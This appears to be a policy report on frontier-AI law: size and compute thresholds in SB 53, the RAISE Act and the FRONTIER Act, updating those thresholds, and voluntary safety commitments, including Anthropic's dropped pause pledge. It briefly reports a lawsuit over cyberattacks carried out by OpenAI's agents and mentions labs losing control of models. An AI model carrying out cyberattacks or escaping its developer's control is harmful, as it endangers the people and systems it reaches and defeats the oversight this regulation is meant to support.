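The five developers below are hypothetical. The startup modifies someone else's model, and the other four each trained a model of their own using slightly more than 10^26 operations.

- **The startup** has $8 million in annual revenue. It takes an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23.
- **The university consortium** trains its model on a free public cluster. The university that leads it takes in $4 billion a year.
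- **The research lab** spent $3 billion last year and has never sold anything.
- **The open-weight developer** earns $60 million a year and gives its models away. It has spent $400 million on AI over three years.
- **The subsidiary** has forty employees and $5 million in revenue. Its parent is a retailer with $20 billion in annual revenue, and the whole group has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years.

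| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | The $1 billion sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer | Unclear, but not large | Not covered |
| University consortium | Probably large | Exempt for academic research, if in New York | Frontier developer, not large | Not covered |
| Research lab | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Covered |
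| Open-weight developer | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Not covered |
| Subsidiary | Large | Large | Large, if its parent is an affiliate | Not covered |

The startup's fine-tuned model is a frontier model, but the startup is not a frontier developer in California or New York, because its own training used only a thousandth of the required compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies in New York that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The same should be true of companies that only lightly fine-tune those models.

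The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois text are less clear. Both refer to someone who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the technical definition, which counts the original run together with later fine-tuning. A strict official could read this as covering the startup. An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have released the original developer from responsibility for a version made by an unaffiliated person, and made that person a frontier developer only if they met the definition themselves. The text the Senate passed omits this clause.

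The result for the university consortium is different under almost every test. The FRONTIER Act's definitions make no exception for universities, but the spending condition keeps the consortium out of the upper tiers. It might stay out even if its project were much larger, because the bill counts amounts that a developer pays or incurs, and the consortium gets its computing time free.

The research lab's case is the most worrying because the lab has enough money to compete with the leading companies, yet it falls in the lower tier everywhere. California, New York and Illinois use only revenue, which doesn't include money from investors. The lab has spent three times the amount required by the FRONTIER Act, but the bill requires companies to meet a revenue test as well. New York's original definition would have covered the lab, as would SB 1047 if any of its models cost more than $100 million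 to train.

A lab that raises billions of dollars usually earns interest on the money before spending it. An average balance of $1.5 billion at 4% would produce $60 million in a year, which is above the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue figure. The bill does not define "gross revenues", so whether the lab counts as large could depend on whether interest is included. At the same rate, the lab would need an average balance of over $12 billion for interest alone to exceed the states' threshold.

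A frontier model could do harm before its developer has any paying customers, which weakens the case for a revenue condition. Somebody could steal the lab's weights, or the lab could lose control of a model it uses internally. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws define catastrophic risk to include a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so the definition covers risks that arise before a model is sold.

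The open-weight developer also falls outside the upper tier, because giving a model away keeps revenue low however many people use it. A cloud company with billions in revenue could host the model and charge for access, but on Davis Wright Tremaine's reading, hosting does not make it a frontier developer in New York. The model could therefore be very widely used without any company having the heavier duties for it. In most real cases, the model would fall below the compute threshold, so the revenue test would not apply. Epoch AI's compute estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about a tenth of the American threshold, so that model would not make DeepSeek a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

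The subsidiary counts as large in the three states because its parent's revenue is included. The parent is a retailer, so this is the effect that Bommasani and colleagues warned about, although the compute threshold means a retailer is affected only if it trains a very large model.

The FRONTIER Act seems to contain a drafting error in its definition of an affiliate. The state definitions cover control "directly or indirectly", but the federal bill covers only an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares an owner with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a parent that owns a subsidiary through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, since it would let a company avoid the upper tier by simplifying its structure.

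### Who needs the exemption?

Supporters of size tests want to keep the market open to new companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a high enough threshold reduces the burden on startups and the pressure towards market concentration, and lets a government with few technical experts focus on the most important companies. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic similarly wrote that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

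Anthropic also pointed out that the bill's requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already do. This strengthens the case for treating newcomers differently, because they would have to build from nothing the safety policies and testing teams that those companies already have.

But the compute line already exempts nearly all the companies people think of as startups. The revenue test benefits only firms that can afford a training run costing around $100 million but earn less than $500 million a year. For such a firm, the $3 million compliance bill in the earlier example is 3% of the cost of one training run. That is a real expense, but it is unlikely to decide whether the firm enters the market. The argument that compliance costs deter entry will become stronger as compute gets cheaper and smaller firms reach the line.

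Critics reply that a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer. Newsom made a similar argument about cost when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting to the bill's focus on expensive models and warning that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous or more so. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made the argument about revenue and asked legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek and quoted the California report's warning.

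Their letter overstated the problem in one respect. It described the bill as covering models above the compute threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. In fact, smaller frontier developers still have to publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. However, the main civil penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers, so the duties on smaller ones are weaker in practice than on paper.

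The critics are right about danger, but removing the size test would not solve the problem they describe. DeepSeek's models are below the compute threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered them even without a revenue test. Removing the test would instead have extended the heavier duties to companies such as the research lab and the open-weight developer. The research lab is a good target because it has both a frontier model and the money to manage it safely. The open-weight developer has a comparable model but much less money, so it is a harder case.

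A spending test separates these two better than a revenue test does. If the FRONTIER Act dropped its lower revenue condition of $50 million and kept its $1 billion spending condition, the research lab would move into the "large" tier, and the startup, the university and the open-weight developer would stay where they are. Replacing the "and" between the two conditions with "or" would be a mistake, because the revenue condition alone would also bring in the university and the open-weight developer.

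## Keeping the definition current

A compute threshold becomes outdated unless someone updates it. Developers learn to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so capable models fall below the threshold. They also spend more on compute each year, so models well behind the leaders rise above it. California, the European Union and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have each chosen a different procedure for updating the threshold.

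### How fast the threshold drifts

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a trend known as algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls to a third of its level each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. That is below both the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one.

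The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI has estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, with a wide margin of error. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

| Assumed rate | Compute for the same capability after three years | Time until it takes less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 years 5 months |
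| Falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| Falls sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1 year 3 months |

After three years, the slowest and fastest rates give answers that differ by a factor of 45. Even a small error in the rate compounds every year, so a legislature can't solve the problem by writing a schedule of automatic cuts into the law. These rates also describe general ability, and the compute needed for a single dangerous skill could fall much faster or slower.

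Individual models show the same drift. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 20 points higher on Epoch's index than Llama 3.1 405B, released 21 months earlier, and by Epoch's estimate it used about a quarter of the compute. Two models can't establish a rate, since Llama may have been inefficient even for its time. But a month after California passed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already pointed out that DeepSeek's models fell below the state's threshold and that further efficiency gains could put riskier models below it too.

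Growth in training compute causes the opposite error. If frontier training compute keeps doubling about every six months, it will grow 64-fold in three years, and a leading lab that started at 10^26 operations would then use 6.4 × 10^27. A company training with slightly more than 10^26 would use less than 2% of that, yet its model would still legally count as "frontier". Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

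### Up or down?

These two errors call for opposite corrections. After three years, a legislature would have to cut the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering the same level of capability, assuming the threefold rate, but raise it to 6.4 × 10^27 to keep covering only the largest training runs. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700, so the legislature must decide what the threshold is for before it can sensibly update it.

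The case for raising the threshold is weaker than it looks. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a model trained with 10^26 operations would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 using the old methods. It would trail the leading models, but it would be much more capable than the models legislators had in mind when they chose the threshold. If those models were dangerous enough to need precautions, this one would be too.

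There are still legitimate reasons to raise a threshold. Models at the old level might turn out to do little harm, or defences might improve, for example if software companies use newer models to fix the flaws that older ones can find. A regulator with a small staff may also prefer to focus on a few companies.

Lowering the threshold would burden the developers it was meant to spare. At the 2024 price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, a training run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations would cost about $3.7 million, and less after three years of falling prices. Many startups and a few university groups could afford that. A lower threshold would therefore need a second condition, such as a test of capability or company size.

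### California's yearly report

The California Department of Technology's first annual report on SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. According to the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources.

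All three aims are relative, although the definitions use fixed numbers. The department could easily justify recommending that the law cover a cheap model that has caught up with the leading models, since it is at the frontier. It would find it harder to justify covering a dangerous model that is well behind them, even though the legislature anticipated such models in the law's findings.

Besides aiming for early, simple and verifiable definitions, the department must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, as well as similar thresholds in federal rules and international standards. If a federal law or regulation defines the same thing, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is of little use for this because it is classified and the department's definition is public.

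The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on all three definitions until the end of May 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two days later, and the FRONTIER Act followed in July. The department can consider both, but the comments it received predate them.

The department does not appear to have published a draft by early December. On 7 August, the state's register of agency reports listed the due date but no filing (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

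Only the legislature can amend the definitions, so even a prompt report does not change them by itself. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Wiblin says that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority, but it takes effect about three months after the session ends.

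The delay can be almost two years. Suppose an important change in training methods becomes public in February 2027, just after the first report. If the legislature waits for the next report in January 2028 and then passes an ordinary law, the new definition takes effect in January 2029. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about eightfold by then.

In November 2026, Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. Its summary counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The summary does not endorse a particular threshold, but the report's account of the law's purpose has a clear implication for scope. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, with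 companies disclosing what they know and public bodies checking it.

If the definition is too narrow, the state may never get the evidence that would justify widening it, because companies below the threshold don't have to report safety incidents. A light reporting duty for companies just below the threshold would help. SB 53 goes part of the way by encouraging developers to report incidents that involve models below it.

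### The European Commission's power

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the thresholds without a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when they no longer reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It does this through delegated acts, which are regulations it adopts under a power granted by the Act itself. The Commission can raise or lower the thresholds, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators.

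Article 97 limits the power. The Commission must consult experts from the member states, and either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period. Either institution can also revoke the power, which lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects.

The Commission has not changed the threshold so far. Ansari still listed it as 10^25 in September 2026, although the number of models above it had grown to more than 30. He describes Erben and colleagues' framework for defining, measuring and updating the threshold as the most technically detailed defence of the European approach. The framework covers only training compute, not the compute used to run a model.

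A fast procedure may therefore go unused. But the Commission has less need for one than California does, because it can designate an individual model below the threshold.

### A federal threshold that only rises

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute threshold and the money thresholds at least once every two years and publish each decision with reasons. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations.

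The bill's criteria for setting thresholds are better than the power it grants to change them, because it allows only increases. The official would have to aim for thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs and inflation. Inflation is a good reason to raise a revenue threshold, but algorithmic efficiency is the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If the official found that dangerous models could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, he or she could only leave the threshold unchanged and ask Congress to act.

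Letting thresholds only rise protects small developers, because no regulation could bring them under the law. But an official who opposes the law could raise the thresholds until the law covered almost nobody. The bill's criteria and its requirement for public notice and comment would give opponents of the change grounds for a legal challenge.

### Three events

The differences between these procedures become clearer when something unexpected happens. Consider three possible events in 2027:

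- **A cheap rival:** A company releases a model in February that matches the leaders but took only 8 × 10^24 operations to train.
- **A stalled year:** No lab improves on the best models of December 2026, although training budgets keep growing.
- **A sudden skill:** A small developer gives a middling model extra training in hacking, and it becomes better at breaking into software than any other model. Its total training compute is 5 × 10^24 operations.

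| Procedure | Cheap rival | Stalled year | Sudden skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's yearly report | Missed, possibly until 2029 | Same models stay covered | Missed, and hard to fit the department's task |
| EU threshold and designation | Commission can designate it | Same models stay covered | Commission may be able to designate it |
| FRONTIER Act | Missed until Congress acts | Same models stay covered, unless the official raises the threshold | Missed until Congress acts |
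| Relative definition with a 12-month limit | Covered once it has been scored | Nearly all models drop out | Missed, unless the rule also compares dangerous skills |

No plausible change to the compute threshold works well for the rival model trained with little compute. California would have to lower its threshold more than twelvefold to cover that one model, and would then also cover dozens of weaker ones. The European approach is better because the Commission can add one model without changing the general rule. A relative definition is even faster because it requires no official decision once someone has tested the model.

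In the stalled year, the ranking reverses, and a fixed threshold works best because little changes. Under a 12-month rule, the leading models would become the standard that others must beat, no model would beat them, and they would lose their frontier status without becoming any safer. The FRONTIER Act could also go wrong if the official raised the threshold because budgets had grown. Some models would then escape the law even though they were as capable as those it already covered.

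None of the four reliably catches a sudden jump in one skill. The Commission has the best chance, but it would have to show that expertise in one field makes the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold. A direct test of hacking ability would show whether a model has that skill, but only if someone ran the test. When Claude Mythos Preview showed such a jump in April 2026, the US government responded with a new executive order in June instead of adjusting an existing threshold.

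### Notice for developers

Developers want a stable rule because they choose their chips, budget and staff months before a model exists. A threshold that changed every month would track the technology better, but a company could begin a training run that the law doesn't cover and find that it does by the time the run ends. With a fixed threshold, however, a company can plan a run to end just below it.

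The FRONTIER Act allows the threshold to rise but not fall, and requires 180 days' notice before a change takes effect. That notice period would be a reasonable compromise if the threshold could be lowered. A lab that started a 100-day training run on the day of the announcement would finish before the new threshold took effect. But developers need little warning of an increase, which only relieves them of duties.

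Combining a slow general rule with a fast exception would keep the definition both predictable and current. The threshold could change on a known date each year, with six months' notice, and a regulator could designate an unusual model at any time. Most developers could then plan with confidence. The few whose models turn out much more capable than expected for their compute would face uncertainty, and they would learn of some duties too late to meet them during training. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than leaving their models out altogether.

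### Who should change the number?

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 provided a faster procedure, letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Amendments in September 2025 replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

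There was a reasonable objection to giving the Attorney General this power, whatever the lobbyists' motives. The same office enforces SB 53, so it could have widened the law and then sued the companies it had just brought under it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. A company facing such a suit would have reason to distrust any new definition from his office.

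That objection supports moving the power to a different body, but the amendments abolished the power instead. The Department of Technology mainly approves and oversees the state's own IT projects, and its advice is not binding. The legislature kept the decision for itself, which makes the definition more accountable but leaves it out of date for longer.

Legislators should decide whether the definition is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger or only the leading models, because that choice is political. Setting the threshold to match is largely technical. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make a strong case that the threshold will need regular revision, because better algorithms, cheaper compute and distillation make fixed thresholds obsolete. A technical agency with no role in enforcement could do this work. It should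 be able to raise or lower the threshold within limits, such as a factor of ten per change, and the legislature should have a few months to block each change.

This is close to the European arrangement, and it carries the same risk that the agency will do nothing. Requiring the agency to publish a reasoned decision every year, even when it decides to keep the number unchanged, would at least make inaction visible. California already has the yearly report, so it would mainly need to give the agency's conclusions legal force.

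Agreement on who can change the threshold may become harder as the duties grow. Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended in November 2026 that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and license independent evaluators. If the legislature attaches powers like these to the existing definitions, companies near the threshold will have much more reason to fight over that authority.

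## Voluntary commitments and legal duties

The consequences of ignoring a duty vary widely for a frontier lab. Suppose Larkfield announces that outside experts will test its hacking model, Heron, before every release, then skips a test to beat a rival to market. What happens to Larkfield depends on the form of the promise.

| Form of the duty | What happens to Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Promise without a sanction | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
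| Promise that becomes enforceable once published | A public authority can fine it for breaking its own policy |
| Condition of a contract or of access | A bank that bought Heron on this condition can cancel, but outsiders can do nothing |
| Statutory duty | A regulator can fine it even if it never promised anything |

The line between voluntary commitments and legal duties is a little blurred. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so even a voluntary promise carries some legal risk if it is specific enough to prove false. The federal review under Executive Order 14409 is formally optional but may be hard to refuse.

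If the law only requires Larkfield to follow its own published policy, rather than setting specific requirements in statute, Larkfield can lighten its duty by rewriting the policy.

### Four sets of commitments

The White House obtained eight commitments from AI companies in 2023. The companies agreed to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward people who report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on major social problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and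 Apple followed in 2024.

The September version replaced the July text's industry-wide comparison with one against the signatory's own best model, and covered any model more powerful than that. A company well behind the leaders could therefore no longer sign without having any models in scope. Neither version set up a way to check what the companies did.

Signatories to the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed to "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and four joined later. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published frameworks. Nine included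 conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary in a narrower sense. A company can decline to sign, but it must obey the AI Act either way. Signing gives it a recognised way to show compliance. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and every later update. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

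OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord calls for four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again, and an independent committee of the board is to receive both sets of findings. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

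The accord adds outside auditors and board committees to the 2023 list. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, not whether a model is safe enough to release.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as settling the matter, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text leaves open the possibility that its measures will one day become law.

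### The laws in force and on the way

| Instrument | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Promise without a sanction |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Promise without a sanction |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Optional way to comply with a statute |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Statute that also makes a company's own framework enforceable |
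| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Statute |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Promise without a sanction |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Statute |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Statute |

SB 53 makes a voluntary practice enforceable. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the written policy for catastrophic risk that many labs already had. The state's attorney general can seek penalties in court of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). A company can change its framework, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

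It is still unclear what counts as breaking a framework. If a policy requires testing "before release" and the company tests an earlier version of the model, a court would have to decide whether the company complied.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

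A company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from releasing a model a month early has little financial reason to fear a single Californian penalty, although penalties for multiple violations can add up and a public lawsuit damages a company in ways that a fine does not. Illinois's audits may matter more than the size of any fine because they can uncover violations that would otherwise go unpunished.

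### The FRONTIER Act and state law

The United States has no comparable federal statute. The closest proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was still a bill in early December 2026. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill has eleven co-sponsors from both parties and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". None of the state laws above contains such a power.

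The main dispute is about preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by the bill's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have displaced state AI laws for three years. The July bill's summary mentions no time limit, but the bill would preempt state laws only on certain subjects. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the central subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

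On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would replace this clause with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether this leaves the industry with its current patchwork of rules. It would, at least where states chose to go further than Congress.

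Under a federal floor, someone must also judge which law is stricter. Imagine that a state requires audits every year and incident reports within 30 days, while the federal law requires audits every two years and reports within 15 days. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, companies would have to follow the state's audit rule and the federal reporting rule. If it compared them as wholes, it would have to decide whether frequent audits matter more than fast reports, and the bill would need to include criteria for that decision.

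According to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The revision would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a version without Republican support would probably need President Trump's signature. He has so far opposed state AI laws, and his executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general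 to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed check of the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company publishes its models' limitations, and looked for answers in what each of the 16 signatories had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

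The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to disclose its security measures. Scores could also be too high. The average for labelling AI-generated media was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got full marks.

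It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would have wanted to advertise that anyway.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in their peers' frameworks.

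This study measures what companies wrote, and a company could do better or worse in practice. Its most useful finding for enforcement is that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break its promise, so an attorney general would have little basis to sue.

Companies also revise their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve such revisions and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then compared the changes with each company's own explanation of its revision. Under a strict standard, which requires an explanation to state what changed and in which direction, 64% of material changes went unidentified, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. Under a looser standard,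 which a general mention of the subject satisfies, 30% of material changes went unidentified.

These figures deserve some caution. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding on documents that included Anthropic's own policies, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Repeated runs of the model gave mostly consistent results, but they could all contain the same misreadings.

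Together, the three studies cover what companies wrote, how they changed it and what they disclosed about their conduct, but none examined a company's internal practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

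The best-known weakening of a framework was by Anthropic, the company with the highest score. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

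Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Without a significant lead over its competitors, Anthropic would no longer pause. The policy instead has a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with a procedure for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

The company's main public reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if the most cautious lab stops, less cautious labs take the lead, and the world may be no safer. A personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the pledge was never as firm as people assumed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions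 that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

A promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going. A lab with a comfortable lead gives up little by waiting, so a pledge to pause only with such a lead gives the public little protection in a close race. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had warned that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry. If every lab accepts Anthropic's reasoning, each can justify continuing by pointing to the others, and none ever has to stop.

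Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do little to slow the field, especially if its rivals soon had models with the same abilities. But the change shows that outsiders should not have relied on the pledge, since the company withdrew it once keeping it looked like a serious disadvantage. The withdrawal was more honest because earlier versions had included a warning, but that warning also made the pledge less valuable from the start.

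SB 53 was already in force in February but did not prevent the change, because it lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic also calls its scaling policy voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu notes that the duties on revision in that document closely follow the wording of the California law. If the separate document is the framework that SB 53 governs, the pledge to pause may never have been legally enforceable.

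Anthropic has been more open than most about its later changes. It revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and its policy page has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3. The page has none for version 3.0, but the company explained that version in a long announcement.

### Flexibility and competition

A major achievement of voluntary practice was to give legislators working examples before they decided what to require. Companies began writing safety frameworks in 2023, before any legislature required them, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also called the 2023 commitments a good first step that was faster and more flexible than legislation.

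Unlike officials, companies also see how a model behaves during training, and they can replace a test within days of finding that it no longer works. A statute that had prescribed the best tests of 2023 would now require labs to run tests whose results are too predictable to be informative.

The same flexibility lets a company relax a safeguard just as quickly. Competition encourages this, because careful testing takes time and a rival that skips it can release first. The pressure is greatest when a commitment is expensive to keep. Publishing a list of a model's abilities costs almost nothing and helps sell the model, while delaying a release for a month could cost a large lab hundreds of millions of dollars. This suggests that companies will tend to keep cheap voluntary commitments and weaken or drop expensive ones, and the record so far is consistent with that.

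If a law covers all the main competitors, a lab that spends a month on testing no longer loses that month to a rival that skips it. Anthropic's argument against acting alone is therefore a good argument for a common rule. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators stepping in. A common rule still cannot bind developers outside its reach. It also has to require the measures that would put a lab behind if it acted alone, and SB 53 does not require anyone to pause.

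California's approach, which Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify" in their Carnegie report, tries to combine company expertise with public enforcement. But fining a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. A lab that promises an outside test before every release risks a penalty whenever it misses one, and it could avoid nearly all of that risk by promising only to test "as appropriate".

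Legislators can reduce this problem by setting a minimum requirement, such as an independent test before release, and leaving the choice of methods to the company. They could also adopt Zhu's proposal that companies list every changed commitment, in addition to giving reasons, when they revise a framework. Companies could still adapt, and a regulator could see within a month whether a lab had improved a test or dropped it.

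## What a frontier lab should publish and what it should withhold

People who ask a frontier lab to be open may mean that it should disclose how it manages risk, including what it tests for, what it finds and what goes wrong. They may also mean that it should be careful with material that would itself create risk, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. Both duties can apply to a single test. If a lab finds that its model can write such a recipe, the lab should tell the public that the model crossed a threshold and what safeguards were added, but nobody outside a small group needs to see the recipe.

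### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires four kinds of document, and the public can read two of them.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least once a year | Everyone |
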